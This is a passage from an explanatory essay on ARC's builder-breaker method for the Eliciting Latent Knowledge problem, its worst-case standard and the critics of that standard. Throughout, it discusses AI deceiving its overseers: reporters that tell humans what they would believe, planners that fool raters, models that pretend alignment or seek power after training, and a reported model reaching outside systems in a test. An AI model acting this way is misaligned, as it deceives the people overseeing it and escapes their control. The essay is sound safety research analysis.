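The hidden information must also matter. In another of their examples, tiny machines influence the neurons in Bob's brain. When Alice asks Bob for a random number and he says 7, the reporter may attribute this to chance, since a person wouldn't expect further explanation. But suppose the machines have replaced the part of his brain that recalls facts, and they make him say that the capital of France is Paris. The explanation that he learned this in school is then unambiguously wrong.

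Knowledge is the hardest of these notions to make precise, and Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of it. One sign they look for is a feature of the model's computation that reliably tracks the fact in question and lowers the model's loss by doing so. A model that predicts the quick swap has such a feature, because without it the model would probably predict an empty pedestal. A builder may still argue that a model with all the signs didn't really know the fact, and human judgement then has to settle the matter.

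They think this does little harm for now, because existing proposals fail in cases where the model's knowledge isn't in much doubt, and a proposal whose only failures were debatable would already be significant progress. This defence is reasonable for invented cases, where the breaker can stipulate what the predictor computes. Applying it to a real network would require finding the relevant feature inside the network.

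### How low the plausibility bar is

A counterexample also has to be plausible, but the standard is low. In a comment on *My research methodology*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah asked how Christiano decides that a failure story is compelling enough to make him look for a new algorithm. Christiano replied that he treats a story as "plausible until proven implausible". The breaker can therefore use a story without showing that it is likely, unless the builder shows that it contradicts itself or something people know about the world.

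This can leave the builder with few ways to respond. In the round about AI assistants, the breaker could answer "no" each time the builder suggested a way for people to learn some fact, and Christiano and colleagues did not see how a builder would find a contradiction in those answers. They also say they are more open to "weird" counterexamples, which seem plausible but unlikely, than the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky was in a similar method he described in 2015.

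Some stories still don't count as counterexamples. Christiano and colleagues ignore a reporter that answers correctly unless the year is 2022, when it says "banana", because they expect realistic regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training data in needlessly odd ways, to prevent this. In his essay, Christiano also excludes stories that depend on the model being too weak to speak a natural language or to understand roughly what humans want. He sometimes adopts an assumption about the world that he thinks makes alignment possible, then discards every story that violates it.

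Shah argued that one generic story seems plausible enough to count as a counterexample to any algorithm. Developers train a model without considering some circumstance. The model learns a rule of thumb that works in every circumstance they considered but fails in the one they missed, which then occurs. Since no designer can consider everything, this story is hard to call implausible for any system that can take a wide range of actions.

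Christiano answered that he basically starts from such a story. He then asks why this rule of thumb would lead the model to kill people in this circumstance, and adds details to see whether the story holds together. He can't specify a billion parameters, so after a limited number of steps he has to admit that the story seems plausible enough. He agreed that this takes discretion, and Shah said he didn't feel able to apply the method himself. Two careful people could therefore judge the same counterexample differently, because one of them demands more detail before accepting it.

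Christiano compares his stories with the hard cases that computer scientists use to test algorithms on graphs, which are networks of points joined by edges. A theorist may also start with a vague description, such as two dense clusters joined by two edges, but can always write out the exact graph if a colleague objects. Nobody can make a story that exact, because it would mean writing out a whole world. Christiano concedes that the theorist's sense of what counts as a hard case is better grounded, but he thinks the difference is usually one of degree.

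### A story that failed and came back

One of the examples in *My research methodology* shows what happens when the builder does find a contradiction. The story is about imitative generalization, which searches for a model of the world that people find probable and that helps them make good predictions. It goes as follows:

1. The AI learns a model of the world in terms of atoms and predicts human behaviour by simulating the atoms that people are made of.
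2. The training data are easy to read off the simulation, perhaps as bits in a simulated computer. The AI therefore never needs to learn which atoms make up a person or a diamond.
3. Any model that predicts the video has to include the low-level facts. Adding high-level facts makes the model less probable and its predictions no better, so the search leaves them out.

The third step is a short calculation. Let *z* be the low-level model, *h* the extra facts about people and diamonds, and *D* the training data. The search maximises

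log P(model) + log P(*D* | model).

Adding *h* leaves the second term unchanged, because *z* already predicts the data as well as possible. The first term changes by log P(*h* | *z*), which is negative unless people are certain of *h*. If, for example, they give the extra facts a probability of one in a thousand, the score falls by about 6.9. People who adopt the winning model can forecast the video but can't tell whether someone has hacked the camera.

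Christiano then noticed that the story was inconsistent. The computer running the simulation is part of the world, so it would have to simulate itself in full detail along with everything else, which is impossible. The story therefore briefly stopped counting as a counterexample to imitative generalization.

Christiano repaired the counterexample by dropping the full simulation. In the revised version, the AI must reason about some parts of the world in a rough, high-level way, but its concepts could still be lower-level than human ones or, more realistically, alien but simpler. The model can still predict the data without the facts people need, and adding those facts still lowers its score. Christiano concluded that the failure could probably happen and went back to improving or replacing imitative generalization. He acknowledged that further detail might reveal other contradictions.

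One reader doubted that the story led to disaster, arguing that the humans would surely notice they couldn't predict the things they cared about and would send the AI back to search for another model. This is a good objection to the story as told, but it may not save the proposal, because a second search under the same scoring rule should favour the same kind of model. The humans could refuse to use any such model, but Christiano argues in a similar case that refusing would make them uncompetitive, so the breaker would still win.

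The repair was legitimate. The impossible simulation had made the story vivid, but the failure came from the scoring rule, and the repaired version reaches the same result from a weaker assumption. A less scrupulous breaker could replace each refuted assumption with a more far-fetched one, or make the story too vague to refute. Christiano's repair loses some precision, because "alien but simpler" is harder to check than "simulates every atom". If nobody can make a story more precise when challenged, Christiano and colleagues take that as a sign that its teller has overreached.

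The method sets no limit on the number of repairs, so a builder who only finds mistakes in individual stories may never finish. A fact that every version would have to contradict is more useful. For example, the fact that no computer can simulate itself and its surroundings in full detail rules out the original story and any repair that relies on a complete simulation, but it doesn't rule out a predictor with unfamiliar concepts. To rule that out, the builder would have to argue that good predictors always have concepts people can translate, or openly assume it.

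### Real networks are messier than the test cases

Some of Christiano's counterexamples are stories in which a neural network runs a single Bayes net or simulates physics atom by atom. Real networks do neither, so many people doubt that anyone can learn much from these stories. In *My research methodology*, Christiano agrees that a network would not learn to do either in practice, but he is sceptical that a method which fails on simple cognition will work on complex cognition.

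He gives two main reasons. First, powerful models will probably take steps that resemble logical deduction, Bayesian updating or modelling physics at some level of abstraction, even if they also do much else. Second, he had seen no alignment method that works *because* a model is complicated. A larger and messier model is more likely to have some part with a given desirable property, such as a neuron whose behaviour people can easily understand, but less likely to have that property in every part.

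Christiano and colleagues add that it would be strange for an honest reporter to work on realistic predictors but fail on a Bayes net, where it is fairly easy to picture what it would do. They also tried other simple test cases, including predictors that reason by logical deduction, and found that similar counterexamples applied to all of them.

This is a good case for fixing failures on simple models, but it doesn't prove that those failures carry over. The argument about parts is strongest if the reporter has to understand the whole predictor. A reporter that only has to detect camera tampering might need just one well-behaved part, and by Christiano's reasoning a larger model is more likely to have one. The breaker can reply that knowledge of some new kind of tampering may be in a different part. That possibility is enough for a counterexample under a worst-case standard, but it doesn't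 show how often the problem would arise.

Messiness may also change when a method fails, so a counterexample on a toy model can correctly show how a method breaks but give a badly wrong estimate of the scale at which it does. In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues imagine a method that works on Bayes nets with fewer than 10⁹ parameters. In a realistic model it might keep working up to 10¹² parameters, because most of them don't specify a single model of the world. They call this a caricature, but a factor of a thousand could determine whether a method fails on the systems people are building or only on much later ones.

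A method could also succeed on simple models and fail on complex ones, which Christiano finds more plausible than the reverse. His answer is to start with simple cases and then move on to messier ones. He and his co-authors expected the later stages to involve experiments.

### Finding one failure and ruling out all of them

Christiano argues that worst-case work can go quickly because it is often easier to think of one way an algorithm fails than to describe how it behaves in practice. A commenter on *My research methodology* called this misleading. To show that a proposal succeeds, researchers need to cover every plausible story, which probably requires the understanding of its behaviour that the method was meant to make unnecessary.

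In symbols, the goal is to find a proposal *x* such that, for every plausible world *y*, *x* is safe in *y*. A single bad *y* refutes *x*, but any number of good ones leaves the claim unproven. Another commenter noted that computer scientists have a standard procedure for problems of this form, which they use to generate programs automatically:

1. Pick a proposal *x* and start an empty list *Y* of counterexamples.
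2. Search for a world *y* in which *x* fails. If there isn't one, stop, because *x* is a solution. Otherwise, add *y* to *Y*.
3. Search for a new proposal that works in every world on the list, and return to step 2.

A finite list of counterexamples makes the problem easier because a builder can check a new idea against each entry, and nobody has to search over proposals and worlds at the same time. The 2022 contest worked this way, using the Alignment Research Center's published counterexamples.

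The comparison also shows where the commenter's objection applies. When the worlds are inputs to a small program, a computer can sometimes establish that no counterexample exists. In the builder-breaker game, the search ends when people can't think of a counterexample, which is much weaker evidence that none exists.

In reply, Christiano didn't dispute the logic. He said the field was a long way from having an algorithm for which failure stories were hard to find, so researchers could keep iterating quickly for some time. If they ever got that far, they would switch to looking for a good reason why no failure story could exist. He thought this might yield a strong security argument, and that applied work should be taking priority by then anyway. His claim about speed therefore applies to rejecting bad proposals, which is the only kind of speed anyone has needed for ELK so far.

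### Recording a counterexample

A counterexample is more useful to later researchers if they can tell what it depends on. A record with four entries is enough to show this.

The first entry should list only the assumptions the counterexample needs to produce the bad result, leaving out robbers, fake screens and other details that only make the story easier to picture. It should also keep any earlier versions and explain why they failed, so that readers can see whether a repair weakened or strengthened the assumptions. Finally, it should mark any new assumptions, as the Alignment Research Center did when it judged the contest entries that hidden messages could defeat.

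The next step is to estimate how likely those assumptions are. The estimate should be for the short list, because extra detail can reveal a contradiction but can never make a story more probable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a researcher gives a 20% chance that a future predictor will have concepts with no short translation, and a 10% chance that, if so, it will get them from low-level physics. The physics version then has a 2% chance of being true, but the counterexample needs only the 20% assumption. If nobody can give a number, researchers should record that, because "plausible" in this game means only that nobody has refuted the story.

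It is also better to estimate how likely a story is than to delete it for being unlikely. A commenter on *My research methodology* described a story in which the predictive model of an agent with safety interlocks wrongly forecasts that tampering with the agent's hardware would leave it untouched. He proposed assuming that this error is very unlikely and supporting the assumption with simulations and experiments. Someone applying an average-case standard could accept that, but someone applying a worst-case standard would still have to count the story. Keeping both the story and the estimate in the record makes it usable under either standard.

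The third entry is how many proposals the counterexample defeats. The breaker can test this by changing the details of the strategy and checking whether the failure remains. A very large predictor defeats nearly every complexity penalty, whereas a reporter that memorises its predictor works against one particular penalty.

The last entry gives an observation that would show the counterexample arising in a trained model, and the result that would count against it. Some counterexamples may concern only systems far more capable than any that exist, and for those the entry should be that no current test bears on them. The table shows how the entries might look for two counterexamples. Its observations are illustrations, not tests that ARC has described.

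| Entry | A very large predictor, against complexity penalties | Alien concepts, against imitative generalization |
|---|---|---|
| What it assumes | As the predictor grows, direct translation becomes complex faster than human simulation does | The best model predicts the data without human concepts, and adding them only lowers its score |
| How likely it is | ARC gives no figure, but thought in 2021 that translating existing models might already be quite complex | The full physics simulation is impossible; Christiano thinks the repaired version could probably happen but gives no figure |
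| What it defeats | Essentially every penalty on the reporter's complexity | The most obvious versions of imitative generalization |
| What would show it arising | In tests with known answers, the smallest truthful reporter outgrows the smallest human simulator as predictors get larger | People using the best-scoring model forecast footage well but can't answer questions about facts the testers withheld |
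| What would count against it | The truthful reporter stays smaller at every size tested | People using the model answer those questions correctly |

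## Choosing the standard and answering the objection that it asks too much

People with different standards can use a record that keeps both the story and its estimated likelihood, but which standard they should use depends on why they are assuming the worst. Researchers assume the worst for several reasons, which people often confuse, and a failure means something different for each.

### Six reasons to assume the worst

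In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris listed six of these reasons after noticing that he had been mixing up two of them.

One of the two is that something is optimising against you. Suppose developers have built an AI with bad aims, and ten clever people look for hidden catches in its proposed actions. Shlegeris expects the AI to find something bad that they miss. Even if only a tiny share of its possible actions would be devastating, the AI is looking for exactly those. In this situation, describing a failure comes close to predicting it, and blocking only some of the AI's options achieves very little. A sceptic has to argue that nothing is searching for the bad actions, that there aren't any, or that even a determined adversary couldn't find them.

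The other is that most of the available options happen to be bad. Shlegeris's example is an argument by Evan Hubinger and colleagues that training has more ways to reach a model that only pretends to be aligned than one that is aligned. Gradient descent doesn't specifically search for models that pretend, so if half the models it might find were aligned, developers would have a 50% chance of getting an aligned one. In this kind of case, describing a possible failure shows almost nothing until somebody estimates how common it is.

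The SmartVault involves both situations. Its planner searches for footage that raters will like, so if some plans fool the raters, the planner is likely to find one. The process that trains the reporter, by contrast, isn't aimed at producing a human simulator. By Shlegeris's reasoning, the owner should worry about the human simulator in proportion to how often training would find it. ARC counts it as a failure if training could produce one at all, so ARC must have some other reason.

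The reason is probably that researchers want a general solution. When cryptographers invented public-key encryption, they assumed that an eavesdropper could read every message, though they didn't believe that somebody was always listening. A scheme that works under that assumption also works when nobody is listening. If no such scheme existed, they would learn that people had to keep eavesdroppers out in some other way. Alignment researchers likewise look for methods that would work without international coordination, or without tools for inspecting a model's internals, though they may expect to have some of both. A proposal that fails under such an assumption is less general than its inventor hoped, but it might still work in every situation anyone expects.

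Someone may also concentrate on bad scenarios because effort matters most there. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(*a* − *d*)),

where *a* is the amount of alignment progress and *d* is the difficulty of the problem. A small amount of extra progress then lowers *p* at a rate of *p*(1 − *p*). That is 0.25 when *p* is 50%, but only about 0.01 when *p* is 1% or 99%, so the same work does about 25 times as much good in the middle case.

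How likely each world is matters too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is an 80% chance that alignment is easy and *p* is 1%, and a 20% chance that it is hard and *p* is 50%. Progress that only helps in the hard world is worth 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 per unit, against roughly 0.008 for progress that only helps in the easy one. By this formula, an optimist should prepare for worlds that are worse than she expects, but a pessimist should work on worlds that are better than he expects. A proposal's failure in a nearly hopeless world would hardly matter to either.

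Small risks can also add up. Shlegeris doesn't think a terrorist is very likely to join the team labelling an AI's training data and poison it, but he suspects about a hundred other scenarios are equally plausible. If each had an independent 0.5% chance of causing a disaster (again an invented figure), the chance of at least one disaster would be about 39%. Removing a single scenario would lower the total by only 0.3 percentage points. A failure of this kind is therefore one of many problems to fix, and it wouldn't be a reason to abandon a whole strategy.

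The last reason, which Shlegeris credits to Ryan Greenblatt, is that people's plans generally turn out worse than they expect. This is a reason to be less confident in any plan, but it doesn't identify a particular flaw. One reader complained that the post doesn't relate this reason to the others, which is fair, since the post spends only one sentence on it.

Mary Phuong suggested separating reasons to *believe* that things will go badly from reasons to *focus* on worlds where they do. People have reason to believe it when they face an adversary or when a large majority of the options are bad. They have reason to focus on those worlds when they want a general solution or want to work where they can be most useful. Calling a scenario far-fetched doesn't answer someone with the second kind of reason, because they may already agree.

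### Why ARC works on the worst case

ARC has reasons of both kinds. Christiano and colleagues fear that a strategy that works for human-level AI will break down soon afterwards, leaving too little time to develop another. For instance, a method that relies on AI systems being unable to outsmart people could fail very quickly once those systems are superhuman in a few key areas. Researchers might struggle to study the problem, or even get a clear warning of it, until the danger was close. Fast progress would make this worse.

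This is a claim about how events will go, and somebody who expects slow progress with plenty of warnings can reasonably reject it. ARC's other reasons don't depend on it as much:

- Extreme cases can be very simple, and a solution has to handle them anyway, so researchers can reason about a tidy Bayes net without waiting for results from messy models.
- They can test many training strategies on paper in the time it takes to implement one.
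- If the game can be won at all, aiming for the stricter goal leaves far fewer strategies to consider.
- They can work on problems that existing models are too weak to show. This advantage shrinks as models improve.

Christiano and colleagues share many machine-learning researchers' worry that alignment theorists get too little feedback to notice when they are wrong. They think the game supplies some, because players who can't make an idea precise when challenged have to count that as a failure. But this feedback comes from other people's arguments, so a mistaken assumption that all the players share could survive for a long time.

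Their report also describes two hopes held by people who expect alignment to work out in practice. One is that ELK will turn out to be easy, so that a reporter trained on easy questions keeps answering honestly. The other is that ELK will be hard only for superintelligent systems, and that people can get by with weaker ones, perhaps using them to solve the rest of the alignment problem. Nobody they had spoken to imagined a good future in which ELK was a real problem that nobody solved.

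Worst-case work is supposed to help even if alignment succeeds because one of these hopes comes true. Someone relying on the first would know where honest reporting is likely to fail and would have alternative strategies ready. Someone relying on the second would know how far to trust methods such as debate. A critic can therefore fairly judge the approach by whether its counterexamples are useful to people who never find a worst-case solution.

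In *My research methodology*, Christiano admits that many people think he has set himself an impossible task, and he calls feasibility one of his biggest concerns. He draws some confidence from theoretical computer science and mathematics, where people surprisingly often either solve a problem or work out why they can't. Worst-case alignment could be as hard as P versus NP, the open question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. He thinks problems that hard are rare, and that people learn something useful even from those.

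He would also feel that he had made an avoidable design mistake if he wrote some code and it began searching for ingenious ways to kill him. But his gut response to the idea that engineers should be able to design a bridge that stays up even in the worst case is "why would that be possible?" So the method partly rests on a feeling that strategic deception is avoidable, and a reader who doesn't share that feeling has less reason to expect the game to end in a win.

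Many proposals use helper models to build or check stronger ones. A helper has to be capable enough to be useful, yet simple enough that people can be sure it isn't deceiving them, and one commenter suggested that perhaps no model is both. The commenter noted that evolution seems to have produced no such creature between the first mammals and humans. If the commenter is right, every scheme that depends on helpers fails, including ARC's strategy of having AI assistants improve human understanding. The argument doesn't obviously apply to the penalties, which try to favour an honest reporter directly.

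### A guide for research

Christiano proposed the game as a test of whether a strategy is ready for people to implement, not whether an AI system is ready for release. He wrote in *My research methodology* that even if theorists found a really good algorithm, investment in applied work would probably end up orders of magnitude larger than investment in theory. Engineers would have to write and debug the code, collect the data, and deal with every difference between real training and the version on paper.

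He also thought there was about a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming, in which case "empirical work is all that matters". He therefore wanted theoretical and empirical work to proceed at the same time. Experiments might also reveal facts that make alignment easier, and it would be better to learn those early.

He also wasn't predicting that everything would go as badly as it could. In the comments, he compared his views with those of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is far more pessimistic. He thought new alignment techniques might remove 25–50% of the total risk, and that Yudkowsky disagreed. But more of their disagreement about the odds came from his belief that "winging it" was much more likely to work until early AI systems had completely changed the situation.

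In Phuong's terms, then, Christiano mostly had a reason to focus on the worst case. If he thought muddling through had a decent chance of working, he can't have thought that every proposal that loses the game is useless. So the objection that the standard would forbid people from using imperfect methods doesn't apply to him, though it would apply to anyone who turned his research method into a rule for deployment.

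### Critics who find it too demanding

Christiano describes one such disagreement. He had worked at OpenAI on iterated amplification, which splits tasks until people can check the pieces. Until about mid-2017 he thought something like it might work without too many big changes, but by early 2018 he thought it needed a fundamental extra ingredient.

The problem was with what a model learns from a very large amount of data. For example, people who know only one language might have to oversee a model's translation into another. The model can learn the second language from a huge amount of text, but justifying a translation might require intermediate results, such as summaries of half the text, that are too large for the model to memorise and take too much computation to work out again each time. In that case, nobody could split the justification into pieces that a person could check.

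Christiano discussed this mostly with his colleague Geoffrey Irving. In the comments on *My research methodology*, Christiano says Irving was never as worried about it. He attributes this partly to method, since he was looking for the worst case while Irving had "the more typical perspective" of wanting something good enough to work in practice.

Irving's position is reasonable if most of the tasks that matter don't depend on this kind of knowledge. But relying on it requires finding out how many do, and whether that changes as models improve. Christiano didn't need that estimate to decide that the method had a gap. He responded with imitative generalization, the search for a predictive model that people can adopt. ARC has counterexamples to that method too, so it's hard to say that his standard got him closer to something usable. But it did lead him to a new idea several years before anyone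 could have tested whether the gap mattered.

Adam Shimi's complaint, in *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* (2022), is about how research makes progress. Shimi wouldn't bet on any existing alignment proposal but thinks the field is advancing anyway, because good science usually builds on ideas that are partly wrong. Copernicus's sun-centred system, for example, at first predicted observations less well than Ptolemy's. Shimi borrows a habit from the investor Paul Graham, who responds to a lame-sounding startup by asking what great company it might grow into. A breaker does nearly the opposite, looking for ways a proposal could fail.

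Shimi disagrees with ELK's constraints, with how ARC states the problem, and with each proposed solution, but he still credits ELK with generating a lot of productive discussion by pushing people either to solve it or to explain why it can't be solved or misses the point. Neither he nor ARC treats a losing proposal as worthless, and ARC kept combining pieces of its broken proposals. The builder's job is to ask what an idea could become. Shimi's criticism would fairly apply to someone who plays only the breaker, or who stops reading once a proposal has lost.

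His commenters also found limits to the historical analogy. One pointed out that plenty of ideas that looked like garbage were garbage, and that the history of science counts an idea as a success if it fails at its original purpose but proves useful for something else, whereas alignment researchers need to solve one particular problem. Another commenter brought up problems that turned out to be impossible, such as finding a general formula for fifth-degree equations using only arithmetic and roots. Mathematicians saved a lot of effort by learning that this was impossible, and the commenter wanted at least a few people to look for a similar result in alignment. Shimi had told the commenter that he was open to this. A test case that every proposal failed would be an informal step toward such a result.

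Alex Turner thinks researchers have made the problem harder than it needs to be. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (Turner, 2022) criticises a common plan in which developers find a loss function that captures what they want, then get an AI to care only about scoring well on it. The loss function must still capture what they want when a very clever AI searches for the highest score. Turner calls this robust grading and suspects it is harder than the whole of alignment.

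Turner's example is an AI meant to make diamonds. If it cares about how many diamonds a grader *expects* from its plan, it doesn't care about diamonds, and it will look for plans that the grader overrates. Turner is 95% confident that such plans exist for any grader of this kind. He would rather train an AI that values diamonds and has no interest in fooling anybody. He compares a loss function, which shapes the network bit by bit, to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. A dog trainer may give a dog a treat for just lifting its front paws, because that helps it learn to stand on its hind legs.

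He argues that people acquire decent values without any robust grader. He cites a woman who had an electrode implanted in her brain to relieve chronic pain and found that she could use it for pleasure. She spent whole days pressing the button and lost interest in her husband and children. The brain's reward system fails badly when somebody optimises it directly, yet most people who grow up with that system come to care about their families.

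Turner also objects to demanding that an AI act acceptably in every possible situation. He says that probably no human has ever met that standard, and that even Gandhi would probably go on a killing spree in some situation. He cares more about the situations an AI will actually get into. If an AI is kind and wants to stay that way, it should avoid situations that would change it.

Asking for more might even do harm. Suppose developers train an AI that cares about people on invented scenarios in which it could break out of its laboratory. In one, it believes someone outside is dying and there is no time to ask permission, so it leaves, and the developers penalise it. The penalty may teach it to obey its overseers, but may also teach it to care less about dying strangers.

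Part of this applies directly to the SmartVault, where a planner searches for footage that gets high ratings, the sort of design Turner thinks nobody should build. Christiano and colleagues would also prefer a world without AI systems that search for plans to fool people, but they think somebody may build them anyway. Turner's advice is most useful to a developer who can compete without such a planner.

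The game doesn't require robust grading. A builder could propose a training schedule in Turner's style, with rewards for small steps, and the breaker would have to describe a bad model that this schedule could plausibly produce. But the builder would then need to explain why training won't produce that model. Turner admits that nobody can predict in enough detail what a network will learn, and he doubts that anyone will have a precise theory of this in time. When an imagined opponent in his essay insists on a tight argument that things will go well, he more or less agrees, and claims only that the bad outcome isn't certain either. That is a good argument against despair, but it doesn't give the builder a way to win.

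Another objection concerns how much power people imagine giving to AI. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says early writing on the subject left him picturing success as building systems that people would happily give almost arbitrary power. He calls this "the wrong standard to focus on" and starts instead with the goal of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI systems that flagrantly goes against human interests.

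This complaint differs from Turner's, because a standard can be demanding in two ways. It can require a lot from the AI, or it can require a little in a very wide range of situations. ARC's standard is the second kind. Christiano wants a model that does "at least roughly what we want" and doesn't strategically deceive people. The reporter only has to answer unambiguous questions that humans already understand, and it doesn't need to know what a good society looks like. Carlsmith's objection still has some force, since ARC wants this modest behaviour however far developers scale up their models. Someone who only needs to get through the next few generations of AI safely could ask for less.

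That is the second of the two hopes in the ELK report, where weaker systems help people solve the rest of the problem. It requires an AI that is good enough at alignment research and trustworthy enough to do it, which is much less to ask for than a strategy that works at any scale. But it is hard to know whether the research is any good. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, focuses particularly on the possibility that difficulty evaluating alignment research will be a barrier to automating it. If people can't tell a sound proposal from one that only looks sound, they are in much the same position as the SmartVault's owner watching the footage. ARC answers that doing more of the work beforehand would help people see whether it can be delegated at all.

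### Critics who find it too lenient

Other readers had the opposite worry, that Christiano made the problem sound easier than it is. His essay originally called egregious misalignment "an extreme and somewhat strange failure mode" that people ought to be able to avoid, regardless of how the facts turn out. Yudkowsky replied that such misalignment is the default result of optimising for almost anything. He feared that a newcomer would conclude that ordinary training was safe unless somebody added strange extra code. He wrote that nobody could describe a safe scheme concretely enough for an ordinary machine-learning engineer to start programming it.

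Another commenter compared this with building bridges. Most possible bridge designs would fall down, but nearly all newly finished bridges stay up. The response was that this comparison relies on somebody being able to sketch a bridge that would stay up, and that nobody can do the equivalent in alignment.

Christiano reworded the sentence but kept the view behind it. He compared misalignment to a computer that starts recording its owner's keystrokes after she unzips a malicious file. Without extensive countermeasures, this may well happen, but it is so far from what the programmer wanted that careful code ought to rule it out. He didn't accept that if optimising for almost anything leads to some result, people's actual attempts to build useful AI must lead to it too.

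Yudkowsky and Christiano were partly addressing different questions. Yudkowsky was describing what happens when nobody has a solution, while Christiano was saying that a solution should exist. So far, no published ELK proposal has survived the game, which supports Yudkowsky's narrower point but doesn't show that Christiano is wrong about what is possible.

Christiano had used the early history of cryptography to defend telling informal stories about failure. Wei Dai, who has a background in cryptography, asked why the comparison didn't make Christiano much more pessimistic, since people still break cryptographic systems even though the field has precise definitions and proofs. He also asked whether Christiano would want proofs for alignment, and what Christiano would do if nobody could supply them.

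Christiano replied that practical systems usually fail because people don't care enough about security. Theorists normally find it easy to think of a possible attack that the security model leaves out, and he expected that somebody had already described most of the attacks Wei Dai had in mind before anyone built the systems. As a test, he suggested comparing a modern version of SSH, a widely used protocol for logging in to remote computers, with a published proof of its security. He guessed that people already knew of an important weakness that the proof didn't cover.

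This only partly answers the worry. If theorists can see most attacks coming, then a long and determined search for counterexamples is worth something. But Christiano's own guess is that SSH has a known hole despite its proof, and a strategy that survives the builder-breaker game won't even have a proof. He thought the two cases differ because alignment may be more about not creating an adversary in the first place, while a person designing SSH can't control whether attackers exist. He wasn't sure how much difference this makes.

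He accepted that surviving the game would not be enough. Before using an algorithm where failure could be catastrophic, he would want theorists to prove whichever of its key properties they could, and to show how it might fail if their assumptions were wrong. He would also want developers to test it on inputs chosen to cause trouble. Finally, he would want them to alter the training procedure in the worst ways they could think of that still left the safety argument intact, then check whether the model still behaved well.

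One commenter described a stricter standard, under which researchers who run out of failure stories must also write out an argument that the method won't fail, using concrete premises that are each very likely to be true. Christiano saw this as a later stopping point in the same process.

Christiano and colleagues point out that even a complete solution to ELK would cover only part of alignment. They leave aside, for example, the complexity of human values and how to make an AI accept correction. They illustrate the gap with Cakey, an AI that is rewarded in training for making delicious cakes and eventually takes over the world to force everybody to rate its cakes ten out of ten. Their rough plan is to capture what Cakey would have learned in a form people can use, and apply ELK to translate it into human concepts. People would then use that knowledge to score possible futures by whether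 humans are safe, and train a new AI on the scores.

Each step could fail, and even if they all worked, the new AI might behave well throughout training and seek power afterwards. Christiano and colleagues think that techniques for finding an honest reporter would help with this too, because in both cases developers have to favour an honest model over a dishonest one with the same score, but this is a hope about future work. A builder who won the ELK game would still have most of this work to do.

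### What developers promise in 2026

The companies that train the most capable models describe their aims differently. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, defines these policies as protocols that keep the risks of advanced models "at an acceptable level". METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023 and counts twelve of them. An acceptable level is above zero, so a company can know about a plausible way for things to go wrong and still meet the standard if it judges the risk small enough.

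On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers catastrophic risks as defined by California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and systemic risks under the European Union's AI Act. It applies to covered models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to models it uses internally, where the concern is that they might get around oversight. OpenAI (2026) wrote in the announcement that its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for how it manages the most serious risks and includes practices that go beyond the law. OpenAI also says it will update the new framework as its own processes and the legal requirements change, whereas ARC wanted a method that nobody would have to revise as models grew.

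Companies do sometimes make pessimistic assumptions. *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (Coulton, 2025) reports that in December 2025 OpenAI was assuming that new models could pose a "high" risk, and planned to reduce it with layers of safeguards. This assumption about what a model can do resembles the cryptographers' habit of supposing that somebody is listening. The safeguards face a less demanding standard, since any one of them may fail so long as the others hold. If three safeguards each missed 10% of dangerous requests, and their mistakes were unrelated, only one dangerous request in a thousand would get past all three. An adversary who looks for requests that defeat all three at once would do better, so whether this calculation applies depends on which of Shlegeris's situations the company is in.

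A policy like this also relies on the company noticing when it has misjudged a risk. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during an internal cybersecurity test. The company tightened the limits on what models could reach and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. In this case it had a warning and time to act on it. ARC fears a failure that comes without warning, and we can't judge how likely that is from a single visible incident.

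Researchers are also adapting safety cases, long used in safety-critical industries, to AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Like the strictest standard in the comments on Christiano's essay, this requires a positive argument, not just the absence of known failures. But the argument only has to show that the system is acceptably safe in the stated context.

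A counterexample from the ELK game has a different use under that definition. Suppose a developer wants to use a reporter trained on easy questions. The human simulator shows that the reporter's answers may be wrong when the vault's plans are too complicated for people to follow. In ARC's game, that counterexample ends the round. Someone writing a safety case could instead restrict the vault to plans that people can follow, but would then have to show that the restriction holds and that the vault still protects the diamond well enough to be worth using.

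## Working out what repeated failure shows

A developer who restricts the vault to simple plans is betting that a proposal that lost ARC's game will still work in the cases that matter. Repeated losses may make this a worse bet, depending on what they imply, but it is easy to read too much into them.

### Four claims

Let *x* be a method and *y* a plausible world, and write S(*x*, *y*) for "*x* is safe in *y*". Four claims then sound alike but differ greatly in strength:

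1. Some method works in every world: ∃*x* ∀*y* S(*x*, *y*). This is what the worst-case standard asks for.
2. Each method that people have tried, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, fails in some world: for every *i* from 1 to *n*, ∃*y* ¬S(*xᵢ*, *y*).
3. One world defeats every method: ∃*y* ∀*x* ¬S(*x*, *y*).
4. Some method works with probability at least 1 − ε: ∃*x* P(S(*x*, *Y*)) ≥ 1 − ε. Here *Y* is whichever world turns out to be real, and ε is the chance of failure that somebody is willing to accept. This is an average-case standard.

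Repeated failure shows only that each method people have tried fails in at least one case, and doesn't rule out methods nobody has thought of. Even that limited conclusion depends on accepting every counterexample, and ARC had doubts about several of its own.

Even a proof that every possible method fails in some world, which would rule out a worst-case solution, wouldn't show that any one world defeats every method. Each world could still have a method that works in it.

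If one world defeats every method, no method can work everywhere. A method could still work with probability 1 − ε, unless that world has a probability above ε. For example, if that world has a 3% chance of being real, no method can satisfy someone who accepts at most a 1% chance of failure, but one could still satisfy someone who accepts 10%.

Suppose three methods each fail in a different world, and each of those worlds has a probability of 0.05. The breaker wins all three rounds, so all three methods are "broken". Yet each method works with probability 0.95, which is good enough for anyone who accepts a 10% chance of failure.

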